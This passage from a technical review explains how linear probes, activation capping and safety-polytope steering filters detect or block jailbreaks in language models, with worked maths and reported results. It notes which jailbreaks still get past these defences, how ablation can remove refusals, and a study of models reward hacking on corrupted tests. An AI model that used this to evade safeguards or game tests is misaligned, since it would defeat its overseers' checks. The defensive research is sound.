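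Results on harmless prompts weaken this evidence that the probe detected the harm and then stopped detecting it. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the highest score anywhere in the prompt also averaged 0.998 for Llama. In all three models, flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless prompt. A probe trained at one position can give meaningless scores at others, and so can filters trained only on the ends of texts, such as that of Chen and colleagues.

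The sequence detector provides stronger evidence that earlier states contain useful information. It compresses each state to 64 numbers and fits two simple statistical models of how these numbers change from token to token, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. It flags a prompt if the first model fits better. Trained on the same plain requests as the probe, it caught 90 to 95 percent of the jailbreaks that the probe had missed, with fewer false alarms on XSTest. However, none of the XSTest prompts were wrapped, so the detector may be responding partly to the length or style of the wrapper. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would show whether it is. Doda treats the method as a diagnostic, not a working defence.

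Another approach is to give the probe a better last token to read. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a short instruction to the user's message that asks the model to classify it, read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and then discard the instruction so that the reply stays the same. On datasets left out of training, this raised average AUROC by up to about four points, with gains in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking of prompts about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. The technique helps only with detection, because the hidden state it uses never feeds into the reply, and a steering filter could not change the reply by correcting that state.

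### Proofs about the classifier head

All these error rates come from test prompts, so they cannot rule out failures on untested prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for proofs instead. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to classify text as harmful or harmless. Each classifier ends in a "head" that computes a linear score from the last hidden state and converts it into a probability of harm, so its boundary is flat. The researchers asked whether the head flags every point in a region of hidden states that represents harm.

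For each classifier, the harmful region is the tightest box around the last hidden states produced by 10,000 toxic texts, with its axes rotated to match the directions in which those states vary most. A new text therefore counts as "harmful" when its hidden state falls inside that box.

A box is easy to check because each coordinate of h contributes separately to a linear score. The safest-looking point in the box is the corner that takes the upper limit of every coordinate with a positive weight and the lower limit of every coordinate with a negative weight. If the barrier rejects that corner, it rejects the whole box. The check takes one multiplication per coordinate. In the running example, where w = (3, 4) and c = −10, the safest-looking corner of a box whose coordinates both run from 0 to 1 is (1, 1). That corner scores −3, so the barrier rejects every point in the box.

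A failed proof is harder to interpret. Suppose the known harmful states are (1, 0) and (0, 2). They score −7 and −2, so the barrier rejects both. But the box around them contains the corner (1, 2), which scores 1, so the barrier would accept it. The proof fails because of this corner, though perhaps no text has a hidden state near it.

In the experiments, the proof failed for all three classifiers, both with a single box and with separate boxes around clusters of similar states. It failed partly because of the boxes' empty corners and partly because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes received harm probabilities between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the classifiers' thresholds. These low scores are real errors, but the proof always fails for a box that contains a misclassified example, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have exposed the same errors without any proof.

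Kezins and colleagues also tried a weaker guarantee. They modelled the toxic states as one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds and calculated what share the classifier flags. This calculation is also exact, because the linear scores of points in a Gaussian cloud are themselves Gaussian. In the running example, a cloud centred on (0.5, 1) with uncorrelated coordinates, each of variance 1, has scores with mean −4.5 and standard deviation 5, so 82 percent of the cloud is on the unsafe side.

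The real shares were 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's share to 100 percent, but it also raised the number of false alarms on 100 harmless test texts from 6 to 59. The shares also depend on how well the clouds fit the states. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between coordinates, because estimating them all would take far more than 10,000 examples. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in a separate test, so its 80 percent may be due more to a poor model of the states than to a weak classifier.

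The largest gap in the proofs is that they start from the last hidden state and do not cover how the transformer turns text into that state. The hidden state of a new toxic text could therefore fall outside the region they cover. For Llama, the single box contained the hidden states of only 23 percent of the toxic texts not used to build it, so even a successful proof over that box would have left most new toxic text uncovered.

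### Probes in production

Despite these weaknesses, probes compare well with other detectors, especially given how little compute they need. In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, a probe caught 60 percent of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent. Llama Guard, a separate language model from Meta that checks text for harm, caught 29 percent with a false alarm rate of 3.0 percent. Llama Guard did much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97 percent compared with the probe's 65 percent.

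A separate model also has to process all the text again, whereas a probe reuses hidden states that the main model has already computed. For *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes at Anthropic to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2 percent the size of the main model, and they added almost no computation. When a probe screened the prompts and passed only suspicious ones to a large classifier, the computation needed for detection fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

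Scores at single tokens are unreliable, so one of the best probes used a running average. At each token, the new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and whether the probe raises an alarm depends on the highest average. Sustained high scores therefore count for more than a single spike. If the average starts at 0, a lone score of 1 raises it to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875.

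In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tested probes for requests to carry out cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14 percent of short attacks, but 99 percent of attacks buried in very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging dilutes the harmful text, since a hundred harmful tokens among 900,000 make up only about 0.01 percent of the average. Using a running average cut the misses on long prompts to 2 percent, but it also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

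The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes the highest weighted average within any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts. Its overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini on the basis of this work. But the selected probe first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, so its success is only weak evidence about how well purely linear boundaries work.

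The best production evidence for a linear probe comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the hidden states from all layers while the model writes. Because each training label covers a whole exchange, training gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange turns harmful later. In tests on an earlier model, probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse, which is a disadvantage for filters that read only one layer.

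Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05 percent. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on everything. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Such attempts are stronger evidence of security than results on fixed test sets, because people can weaken a hidden-state detector by optimising against it.

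These figures also show the base-rate problem, since only about 1 in 110 of the probe's alarms led to a refusal. Anthropic can accept so many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check, whereas the steering filters described so far edit the hidden state at every alarm without checking again.

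## Moving a hidden state across one linear boundary

When b(h) is negative, infinitely many corrections θ would move the hidden state back to the safe side. For a flat boundary, an exact formula gives the shortest one.

### The shortest correction

The filter solves

minimise ‖θ‖²
subject to w·(h + θ) + c ≥ m.

The developer chooses the margin m. With m = 0 the state stops on the boundary, and with a positive m it moves past the boundary. Since w·(h + θ) + c equals b(h) + w·θ, the constraint requires w·θ ≥ m − b(h), so the correction must raise the score by at least this shortfall.

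If b(h) is already m or more, there is no shortfall and θ = 0. Otherwise, write θ = aw + r, where r is perpendicular to w. The part r adds ‖r‖² to the cost and nothing to the score, so the best choice is r = 0. The constraint then becomes a‖w‖² ≥ m − b(h), and the smallest a that satisfies it gives

θ = ((m − b(h)) / ‖w‖²) w.

This correction has length (m − b(h))/‖w‖, which for m = 0 is the distance from the state to the boundary. It moves the state at right angles to the boundary, to the nearest point that meets the constraint. This operation is projection onto a half-space.

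In the running example, w = (3, 4), c = −10 and ‖w‖² = 25, and the state (1, 1) scores −3. For m = 0, the correction is (3/25)·(3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), which moves the state 0.6 units to (1.36, 1.48). For m = 1, it is (4/25)·(3, 4) = (0.48, 0.64), which moves the state 0.8 units to (1.48, 1.64). Other routes to the boundary are longer than the 0.6-unit move for m = 0. Changing only the first number takes 1 unit, and changing only the second takes 0.75.

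The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a general test for the solution of a constrained problem, lead to the same formula. They attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and require, besides the constraint itself, that

- 2θ = λw, so the correction points along w;
- λ · (b(h) + w·θ − m) = 0, so either λ is zero or the corrected state scores exactly m.

If λ = 0, then θ = 0, which is acceptable only if the state's score is already at least m. Otherwise λ = 2(m − b(h))/‖w‖². The squared length is strictly convex and a half-space is convex, so a θ that passes the test is the only minimum. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which ‖θ‖² grows with the margin m. In the example, λ rises from 0.24 at m = 0 to 0.32 at m = 1, while the squared length rises from 0.36 to 0.64.

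The scale of w determines how far into the safe region a given margin m reaches. With an SVM's scaling, m = 1 is the edge of the strip around the boundary.

Which correction is shortest also depends on how we measure length. The formula treats a one-unit step as equally long in every direction, although hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, instead use the Mahalanobis length, which measures an edit relative to the spread of the states. Minimising that length gives a correction along Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states.

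With the spread from the earlier example of linear discriminant analysis (variance 1 in the first entry, ¼ in the second and no correlation), the correction for (1, 1) becomes about (0.69, 0.23). It is longer than the ordinary correction in Euclidean distance (0.73 against 0.6) but shorter relative to the spread (0.83 against 1.03). It also points along (3, 1), the difference between the class averages in that example. The ordinary correction follows the direction that best separates the classes, which may not be the direction in which their averages differ.

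### LiSeCo

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, is Cheng and Amo Alonso's version of this rule. Each controlled layer has its own probe, which computes a linear score v·h and passes it through an increasing function ν to estimate an attribute of the text, such as toxicity. The user sets a permitted range for the attribute, from α_min to α_max. Their theorem gives the smallest correction at that layer:

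- If ν(v·h) is above α_max, θ = ((ν⁻¹(α_max) − v·h) / ‖v‖²) v.
- If ν(v·h) is below α_min, θ is the same expression with α_min in place of α_max.
- Otherwise, θ = 0.

The inverse function ν⁻¹ converts a limit on the attribute into a limit on the linear score. The permitted states form a slab between two parallel flat boundaries. No state can be beyond both boundaries, so the formula for one half-space is enough. The lower limit lets a user raise an attribute as well as reduce it.

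A toxicity filter needs only the upper limit. With a logistic probe and a maximum toxicity probability p, the correction is

θ = ((ln(p/(1 − p)) − v·h) / ‖v‖²) v

whenever the probe's estimate exceeds p. Here v points toward toxicity, so in the present notation w = −v, c = ln(p/(1 − p)) and m = 0. Suppose ‖v‖ = 2 and the probe puts the probability of toxicity at 90 percent, which is a linear score of about 2.2. A limit of p = 0.1 requires a score of −2.2, so the filter moves the state 2.2 units. A limit of p = 0.005 would move it 3.7 units.

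At every token, LiSeCo applies this rule after each controlled layer and passes the result to the next layer. This adds one multiplication of two vectors and at most one vector addition per controlled layer. The filter needs no gradients (derivatives computed backward through the model), which some earlier methods had to calculate at every token.

### One problem per layer

Cheng and Amo Alonso first state a harder problem, in which the corrections at all controlled layers are chosen together to minimize the sum of their squared lengths. A correction at one layer changes the states at all later layers, so a slightly larger correction early on may avoid the need for a bigger one later.

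A toy model with one number per state shows the difference. Suppose the state after layer 1 is −1, layer 2 turns a state x into 2x − 1, and the state must be at least 0 after each layer. A filter that treats each layer separately adds 1 after layer 1. Layer 2 then produces −1, so the filter adds 1 again, and the squared lengths of the two corrections sum to 2. A filter that chooses both corrections together adds 1.2 after layer 1. Layer 2 then produces −0.6 and the filter adds 0.6, which lowers the sum to 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8.

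The standard way to plan ahead is dynamic programming, which solves for the last layer first and works backward. But a transformer layer is a complicated nonlinear function, so the joint problem has no closed-form solution. A numerical search could settle on a poor solution, and it would need gradients on every forward pass, which would slow generation. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore solve a separate problem at each layer, taking the incoming state as given.

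The corrections may then be larger in total than necessary, but every constraint still holds. Cheng and Amo Alonso accept this because the length of the corrections is only a proxy for how much the text changes. That seems reasonable, since a short correction in a sensitive direction can change the output more than a long one in a less sensitive direction. Correcting a single layer would avoid the problem, but in their tests of switching text from English to Spanish, this worked less well than correcting many layers.

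### What the formula guarantees

After the correction, the probe's score at each controlled layer lies within the permitted range, apart from rounding errors. This holds for every hidden state, including states unlike any in the training data, even if the probe measures toxicity incorrectly. Cheng and Amo Alonso checked this in three models with narrow target ranges between 0 and 1, and the corrected states scored within them. Since this result follows from the arithmetic, the check confirms only that the code works.

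The guarantee applies only at the point of correction. Later layers can undo the change, so LiSeCo checks again. Even a correct score at the last layer does not determine which token the model picks. The guarantee would extend to text only if the probe could predict the attribute of the finished text exactly from every possible hidden state. Cheng and Amo Alonso say this rarely holds, and in their experiments even extreme limits did not eliminate toxic text.

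### Fixed vectors and deleted directions

A simpler way to steer is to add the same vector to every state. In Contrastive Activation Addition, this vector is the average difference between the hidden states for paired answers, where one answer shows some behaviour and the other does not. The developer multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the hidden state at every token of the reply.

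Adding a fixed vector along w solves the filter's problem in reverse. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that, among corrections of a fixed length, the same vector improves the score most for every state. This vector is therefore too short to move states far on the unsafe side across the boundary, and it moves safe states unnecessarily.

Another method is to delete a direction, which researchers call directional ablation. It subtracts the part of the state that lies along w:

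h ← h − ((w·h) / ‖w‖²) w.

After deletion, w·h = 0 for every state. Researchers have used deletion mostly to study or remove a behaviour, for example to make a model stop refusing requests. It is flawed as a safety filter because it gives every state the same score, c, whether or not that score is safe.

The shortest correction is equivalent to deleting the part of the state along w and then adding ((m − c)/‖w‖²) w, which is just enough to reach the required score. For (1, 1) with m = 0, deletion gives (0.16, −0.12), and adding (1.2, 1.6) gives (1.36, 1.48), as before. If c = m = 0, the added term is zero, so deletion and the shortest correction make the same edit to unsafe states, but only deletion also edits safe ones.

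The table shows the results of the three methods on four states in the running example. The fixed vector is (0.36, 0.48), the right correction for the state (1, 1). Each cell gives the score after the edit, with the distance moved in brackets.

| State | Score before | Shortest correction, m = 0 | Fixed vector | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −6 | 0 (1.2) | −3 (0.6) | −10 (0.8) |
| (1, 1) | −3 | 0 (0.6) | 0 (0.6) | −10 (1.4) |
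| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 (0) | 4 (0.6) | −10 (2.2) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 (0) | 7 (0.6) | −10 (2.8) |

Here deletion makes every state unsafe and moves the safest state farthest.

Moving safe states matters because constant steering can damage a model's other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured the damage from Contrastive Activation Addition in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping a cautious estimate of the drop in performance on three benchmarks within a set limit, then tested that strength on new questions.

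When benchmark scores were allowed to drop by at most one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the settings changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7 percent with a limit of three points and 76.8 percent with five. Some settings within these limits still harmed abilities that the three benchmarks do not cover. Raj tested only constant steering, so the results do not show how much damage a filter avoids by acting only on unsafe states.

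### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the half-space rule to a model's persona, the character it plays in a conversation. Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, but a user can ask them to play a criminal as a jailbreak, and a long emotional conversation can also draw them out of the role. The paper's method, activation capping, is meant to keep the hidden state near its usual assistant position.

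To find the direction, Lu and colleagues put 240 questions to each model, both in its default mode and while it played each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for fully played characters from the average default state. The resulting direction v is the Assistant Axis. Capping then applies

h ← h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v,

which leaves the state alone if v·h is at least τ and otherwise raises v·h to τ. Despite its name, the method enforces a minimum here. It is the formula for the shortest correction with w = v, c = −τ and m = 0, provided that v has length 1. For any other length, the missing division by ‖v‖² matters. In the running example, leaving it out would make the correction (9, 12), which is 25 times too long.

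Lu and colleagues tested four values of τ and several ranges of layers. Setting τ at the 25th percentile of v·h in their question data gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. Capping one layer had too little effect, so at every token they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested these two models on 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 percent of the time across the models in the study, so even a 60 percent reduction would leave about 26 to 35 percent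 of them working. The researchers also chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller.

In replays of several long conversations, capping also prevented some dangerous replies. Llama had come to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but the capped model recognised the user's distress. The replays kept the simulated user's messages fixed, so they do not show how a conversation would develop if the user responded to the capped model.

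The boundary in activation capping separates assistant-like states from role-play, not safe text from harmful text. Lu and colleagues note that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. A cap corrects both. There is also no particular reason to expect a cap to stop a harmful answer that the model gives in its normal assistant voice, and the jailbreak tests covered only persona-based attacks.

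The τ chosen for capping is close to the average value for default replies. If those replies scatter evenly around their average, about half fall below τ and receive at least a small correction. Anthropic, though, presents capping as a method that leaves most behaviour untouched, because constant steering toward the assistant could hurt capabilities.

The cap may act on ordinary states even more often in languages other than English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared Qwen3-32B's average default state in 31 languages with a threshold set in English. Only the English average was above the threshold, so the cap would move the average state in the other 30 languages. It would move the states furthest in languages with little text on the web. The axis also changes direction between languages. Its cosine similarity to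 the English axis, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so its effect on replies in these languages is unknown.

### Capping against constant steering

In theory, a filter that moves only unsafe states should do less damage than adding a fixed vector to every state. Meek and colleagues compared the two on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a test instead of solving the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, and steered it along a direction separating reasoning that leads to cheating from reasoning that rejects it. Their filter, a cap, sets a maximum on the state's component along this direction because the direction points toward cheating.

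Without steering, the model cheated in 27 percent of 60 runs. Both a moderate cap and a small fixed vector reduced this to 3 percent. The model solved 75 percent of the ordinary versions of the tasks without steering, 77 percent with the cap and 72 percent with the fixed vector. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Capping disturbed the hidden states less but did not produce a clear gain in capability.

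Meek and colleagues compared capping with constant steering on 309 everyday writing and question-answering tasks, training a separate vector for each method. Constant steering did slightly better. The strongest cap they report reduced cheating from 42 to 18 percent, and 8 percent of the answers were degenerate, meaning broken or unusable. Constant steering reduced cheating to 12 percent, with 6 percent degenerate answers.

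One possible reason is that a fixed vector also moves the harmful states that a filter's classifier misses and the filter therefore leaves unchanged. If the state (1, 2) in the running example led to harmful text, the half-space rule would leave it unchanged because its score is 1. The fixed vector would raise that score to 4, which might change the reply.

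## Several linear constraints: the safety polytope

A single linear barrier measures all harm along one direction. But a racist insult and instructions for making a weapon may have little in common, and a boundary that catches both may also exclude many harmless states. A filter can instead use several linear barriers and accept a state only if it satisfies all of them. The safe region is then an intersection of half-spaces, called a safety polytope, and each of its flat sides is a facet.

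### What extra boundaries add

Write the two numbers of a state as (x, y), and add a second constraint to the running example, x ≥ 1.4. The barriers are now

b₁ = 3x + 4y − 10 and b₂ = x − 1.4.

The state (1, 3) scores 5 on the first constraint and −0.4 on the second, so it fails the second. The state (3, 0) scores −1 and 1.6, so it fails the first. Their midpoint (2, 1.5) scores 2 and 0.6 and passes both. No single linear constraint could reject the two outer states and accept their midpoint.

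Like a single boundary, a polytope cannot accept two states and reject one between them. It therefore suits data in which the safe states form one compact region with different kinds of harm around it. If harm occurs in small pockets among harmless states, adding facets will not isolate it.

A single boundary can separate almost any labelling in thousands of dimensions, but Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues argue in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* that it may leave only a narrow gap between the classes, in which case it will probably do worse on new data. This happens when one class consists of several clusters with conflicting patterns. Giving each cluster its own boundary, as a facet of the polytope, widens the gaps.

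The evidence on whether harm forms such clusters is mixed. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the direction from harmless to harmful instructions differed between categories of harm in every model, and more clearly in newer models such as Llama 3. But *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fits a separate linear probe to each of many kinds of harm and reports that the probes' directions lie close to a single line. These findings can both be true, because if many directions of equal length are all 18 degrees apart, one shared direction still accounts for about 95 percent of their total squared length. It is unclear whether the remaining differences matter enough to a filter to justify extra facets.

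### The nearest point that satisfies every constraint

The state (1, 1) scores −3 and −0.4, so it violates both constraints. A filter could apply the formula for one half-space to each constraint in turn. Projecting the state onto the first boundary gives (1.36, 1.48), which is still 0.04 short of the second. Projecting that point onto the second boundary gives (1.4, 1.48), which satisfies both constraints.

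The nearest point to (1, 1) that satisfies both constraints is (1.4, 1.45), at a distance of 0.602, so the correction to (1.4, 1.48), at a distance of 0.625, is not the shortest. The order also affects the result, since starting with the second boundary leads to (1.616, 1.288), at a distance of 0.68.

The two projections overshoot because w₁ = (3, 4) and w₂ = (1, 0) point partly the same way. Moving along w₂ also raises b₁, so the first step was longer than it needed to be. Ouyang (2020), in *Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes*, worked out all the cases for two half-spaces:

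- If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular or parallel, one pass over the two boundaries gives the nearest point.
- If w₁·w₂ is positive, as it is here, one pass always reaches the safe region but may miss the nearest point.
- If w₁·w₂ is negative, fixing one constraint can break the other, but repeated passes converge to the nearest point.

The last case occurs if the second constraint is x ≤ 1.2 instead. The first projection again gives (1.36, 1.48), which violates the second constraint. The second projection gives (1.2, 1.48), where b₁ is −0.48. Each further pass closes 64 percent of the remaining gap to the nearest point, (1.2, 1.6).

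The exact answer for x ≥ 1.4 comes from the KKT conditions. The correction must be a sum θ = μ₁w₁ + μ₂w₂ with no negative weights, and a weight can be positive only if the corrected state lies on that facet. If it lies on both, θ must raise b₁ by 3 and b₂ by 0.4:

25μ₁ + 3μ₂ = 3
3μ₁ + μ₂ = 0.4

The solution is μ₁ = 0.1125 and μ₂ = 0.0625, so θ = (0.4, 0.45). Both weights are positive, which confirms the guess that the corrected state lies on both facets. The number of possible guesses grows from four with two facets to more than a billion with 30, so a solver needs a more efficient method than trying each one.

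Vestini and Kempf (2025) note in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* that there is no known closed formula for the nearest point in a general polytope. With many facets, repeated projection is only guaranteed to approach some point that satisfies them all, which may not be the nearest. Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest point by recording how it moved the state at each facet and undoing that move before projecting onto the same facet again. In the running example, the first three passes end at (1.4, 1.48), (1.4, 1.461) and (1.4, 1.454), approaching the nearest point at (1.4, 1.45).

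The algorithm can also stall, repeating the same points for an arbitrarily long time before it makes progress. In Vestini and Kempf's two-dimensional example, it stalled until the sixteenth pass. They derived a formula for the length of a stall, which lets the program skip it. Even so, stopping after a fixed number of steps does not guarantee a state inside the polytope, a drawback for a filter that has to finish before every token.

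Exact projection is practical when the problem is small. The method in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) steers models away from wasteful reasoning rather than harm. It compresses each hidden state to 10 to 16 numbers, finds the nearest point that meets eight linear constraints, and maps the change back to the full state. To save time, it divides the compressed space into regions in advance and intervenes only at the breaks between reasoning steps.

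### The argument for flat facets

Chen and colleagues call their filter SaP, for Safety Polytope. Their theoretical argument for flat facets starts from the constrained Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards while keeping certain costs below fixed limits. For a language model, the situation at each step is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

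They build on a result from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used driving as an example. Suppose a list of features f describes each situation and action, and every cost is a weighted sum φ·f. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) then has an expected total cost of φ·F, where F lists its expected total of each feature, with later steps counting for less. Each limit φ·F ≤ ξ defines a half-space, so the safe policies form a polytope.

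So if several policies are safe, any policy whose F lies between theirs is safe too. A developer can observe safe drivers, draw the smallest convex shape around their feature totals, and treat any policy whose totals fall inside it as safe, without needing examples of unsafe driving.

The proof does not carry over to SaP, for three reasons:

- It concerns totals over a whole run, whereas SaP judges one hidden state at a time. A policy whose cost is 0 at half its steps and 1 at the rest meets an average limit of 0.6, although half its steps exceed 0.6.
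- It assumes that costs are linear in the chosen features. Nobody has shown that harm is linear in a model's hidden states.
- The safe shape in the proof encloses only mixtures of demonstrated policies. SaP places its facets between safe and unsafe examples, so its safe region can extend far beyond any safe example.

The first gap would be harmless on its own, because if every step stays below a limit, the average does too. The other two are more serious. Because of them, the decision-process argument only gives a reason to try a polytope, and the case for its safety depends on experiments.

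### Training the facets

SaP learns its facets with a version of the Convex Polytope Machine, the classifier that Kantchelian and colleagues introduced. A safe example must be on the safe side of every facet, but an unsafe example needs to be on the unsafe side of only one. In the present notation, training minimises

Σ over safe i, Σ over k, max(0, 1 − bₖ(hᵢ))
+ Σ over unsafe i, max(0, 1 + b_z(hᵢ))
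+ λ Σ over k, ‖wₖ‖²,

where k runs over the K facets and z is the facet assigned to unsafe example i. Normally this is the facet with the lowest score for that example.

With the two barriers of the running example:

- An unsafe example at (1, 1) scores −3 and −0.4. Training assigns it to the first facet, and it costs nothing.
- An unsafe example at (1, 2) scores 1 and −0.4. It goes to the second facet and costs 0.6.
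- A safe example at (2, 2) scores 4 and 0.6. It costs nothing at the first facet and 0.4 at the second.

With one facet, this is the soft-margin SVM. With K facets and fixed assignments, it splits into K separate SVMs, each separating all the safe examples from the unsafe examples assigned to its facet. But the assignments change as the facets move, which makes the problem non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution.

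Kantchelian and colleagues found that most examples were often assigned to a few facets, leaving the others unused. To correct this, they track the entropy −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of examples assigned to facet k. With four facets, entropy is 0 if one facet has all the examples and 2 if each has a quarter. When entropy falls below a chosen minimum, the algorithm assigns the next example to a facet that raises it. Chen and colleagues also use entropy to encourage balanced use of the facets, and they replace the 1 in the loss with an adjustable margin.

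### The concept encoder

SaP does not apply its facets directly to the hidden state. It first passes h through a concept encoder, a small trained layer that multiplies h by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. A penalty during training keeps most of the resulting features at zero, in the hope that each active feature will stand for a recognisable concept. If g(h) is the list of features, each barrier has the form

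bₖ(h) = wₖ·g(h) + cₖ.

Constraints that are linear in the encoder's features need not be linear in the hidden state h. Suppose the state is a single number x and the encoder produces two features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Requiring the features to sum to at least 1 is a linear constraint on them, but it accepts x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 and rejects the values in between. The safe region has two separate pieces, so no intersection of half-spaces in the original space can produce it.

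The encoder thus lets SaP represent nonlinear boundaries in the hidden-state space. However, the exact projection formulas no longer apply, because they require constraints that are linear in the state being corrected.

### Correction by gradient steps

If the newest hidden state violates any facet, SaP searches for a nearby state by gradient descent. Each step moves the state slightly in the direction that most reduces a loss, which penalizes both distance from the original state and facet violations. After 100 steps, SaP replaces the original state with the edited one.

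This kind of penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. In the running example with only the first barrier, suppose the filter minimises ‖θ‖² plus ρ times the amount by which b₁ is still below zero. With ρ = 0.12, the best correction for (1, 1) is (0.18, 0.24), which raises the score only from −3 to −1.5. The state reaches the boundary only if ρ is at least 0.24, the value of the multiplier in the exact solution.

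SaP's search may also fail to reach the minimum in one hundred steps, and it can get stuck at a poor local solution because the encoder makes the boundaries curved. Unlike LiSeCo, SaP does not guarantee that the corrected state meets its constraints, even according to its own classifier.

### Attack tests

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three models with nine attack methods on HarmBench, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

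| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57 | 11.81 |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

Adaptive Attack accounts for 11.1 of the 11.81 points in Qwen2's average because it succeeded every time despite SaP. SaP stopped almost all the other attacks on that model, but an attacker who could choose the method would still have always succeeded. For Ministral, the nine separate results average about 3.0 percent, slightly less than the 3.25 percent given in the paper.

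SaP also sometimes made the model produce incoherent text. An incoherent reply gives the attacker nothing useful, so it counts as a successful defence. Some of the fall in attack success may come from broken replies rather than refusals or safe answers. MMLU is a poor check for this because multiple-choice answers require very little text.

The test without the encoder is the most informative one for linear barriers, because the facets are then flat in the hidden-state space. In that test, attacks on Ministral-8B succeeded 51.5 percent of the time. The undefended model averaged about 47.9 percent on the same seven attacks, so the flat polytope gave no protection overall. The encoder, which makes the boundaries nonlinear, was essential to SaP's success on this model. This test cannot show whether the flat facets were in the wrong place or the gradient steps moved the states in directions that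 had little effect on the text.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the polytope with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. The MLP classified texts about as accurately as SaP but defended the models less well. Accurate classification does not guarantee good corrections, because gradient steps can raise a network's safety score through quirks of the network without making the reply safer. The MLP may have been more prone to this. SaP with its encoder is itself a small neural network with a particular structure, so the comparison favours that structure over a generic network but does not show that flat boundaries work better than curved ones.

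### How many facets, and what they respond to

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of facets from 1 to 60 on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that people labelled for 14 categories of harm. Defence stopped improving at about 20 to 30 facets, and classification accuracy levelled off at about 30 to 40. Extra facets do not seem to cause much overfitting. Kantchelian and colleagues likewise found that adding facets kept lowering test error on handwritten digits, web addresses and news articles.

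SaP's training labels marked each text as safe or unsafe but did not include the category of harm. Individual facets still came to respond mainly to particular kinds of harm. This could help a developer see why the filter rejected a state, or relax one constraint without changing the others.

The entropy term partly explains this, since it pushes training to divide the unsafe examples among the facets. It does not require the division to follow meaning, so the match with human categories is a finding about the model's features. But a facet that responds to texts about drugs may be detecting the topic instead of the harm. Training discourages this only if the data include enough safe texts about drugs, because every facet has to accept those too.

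### Two planes per category

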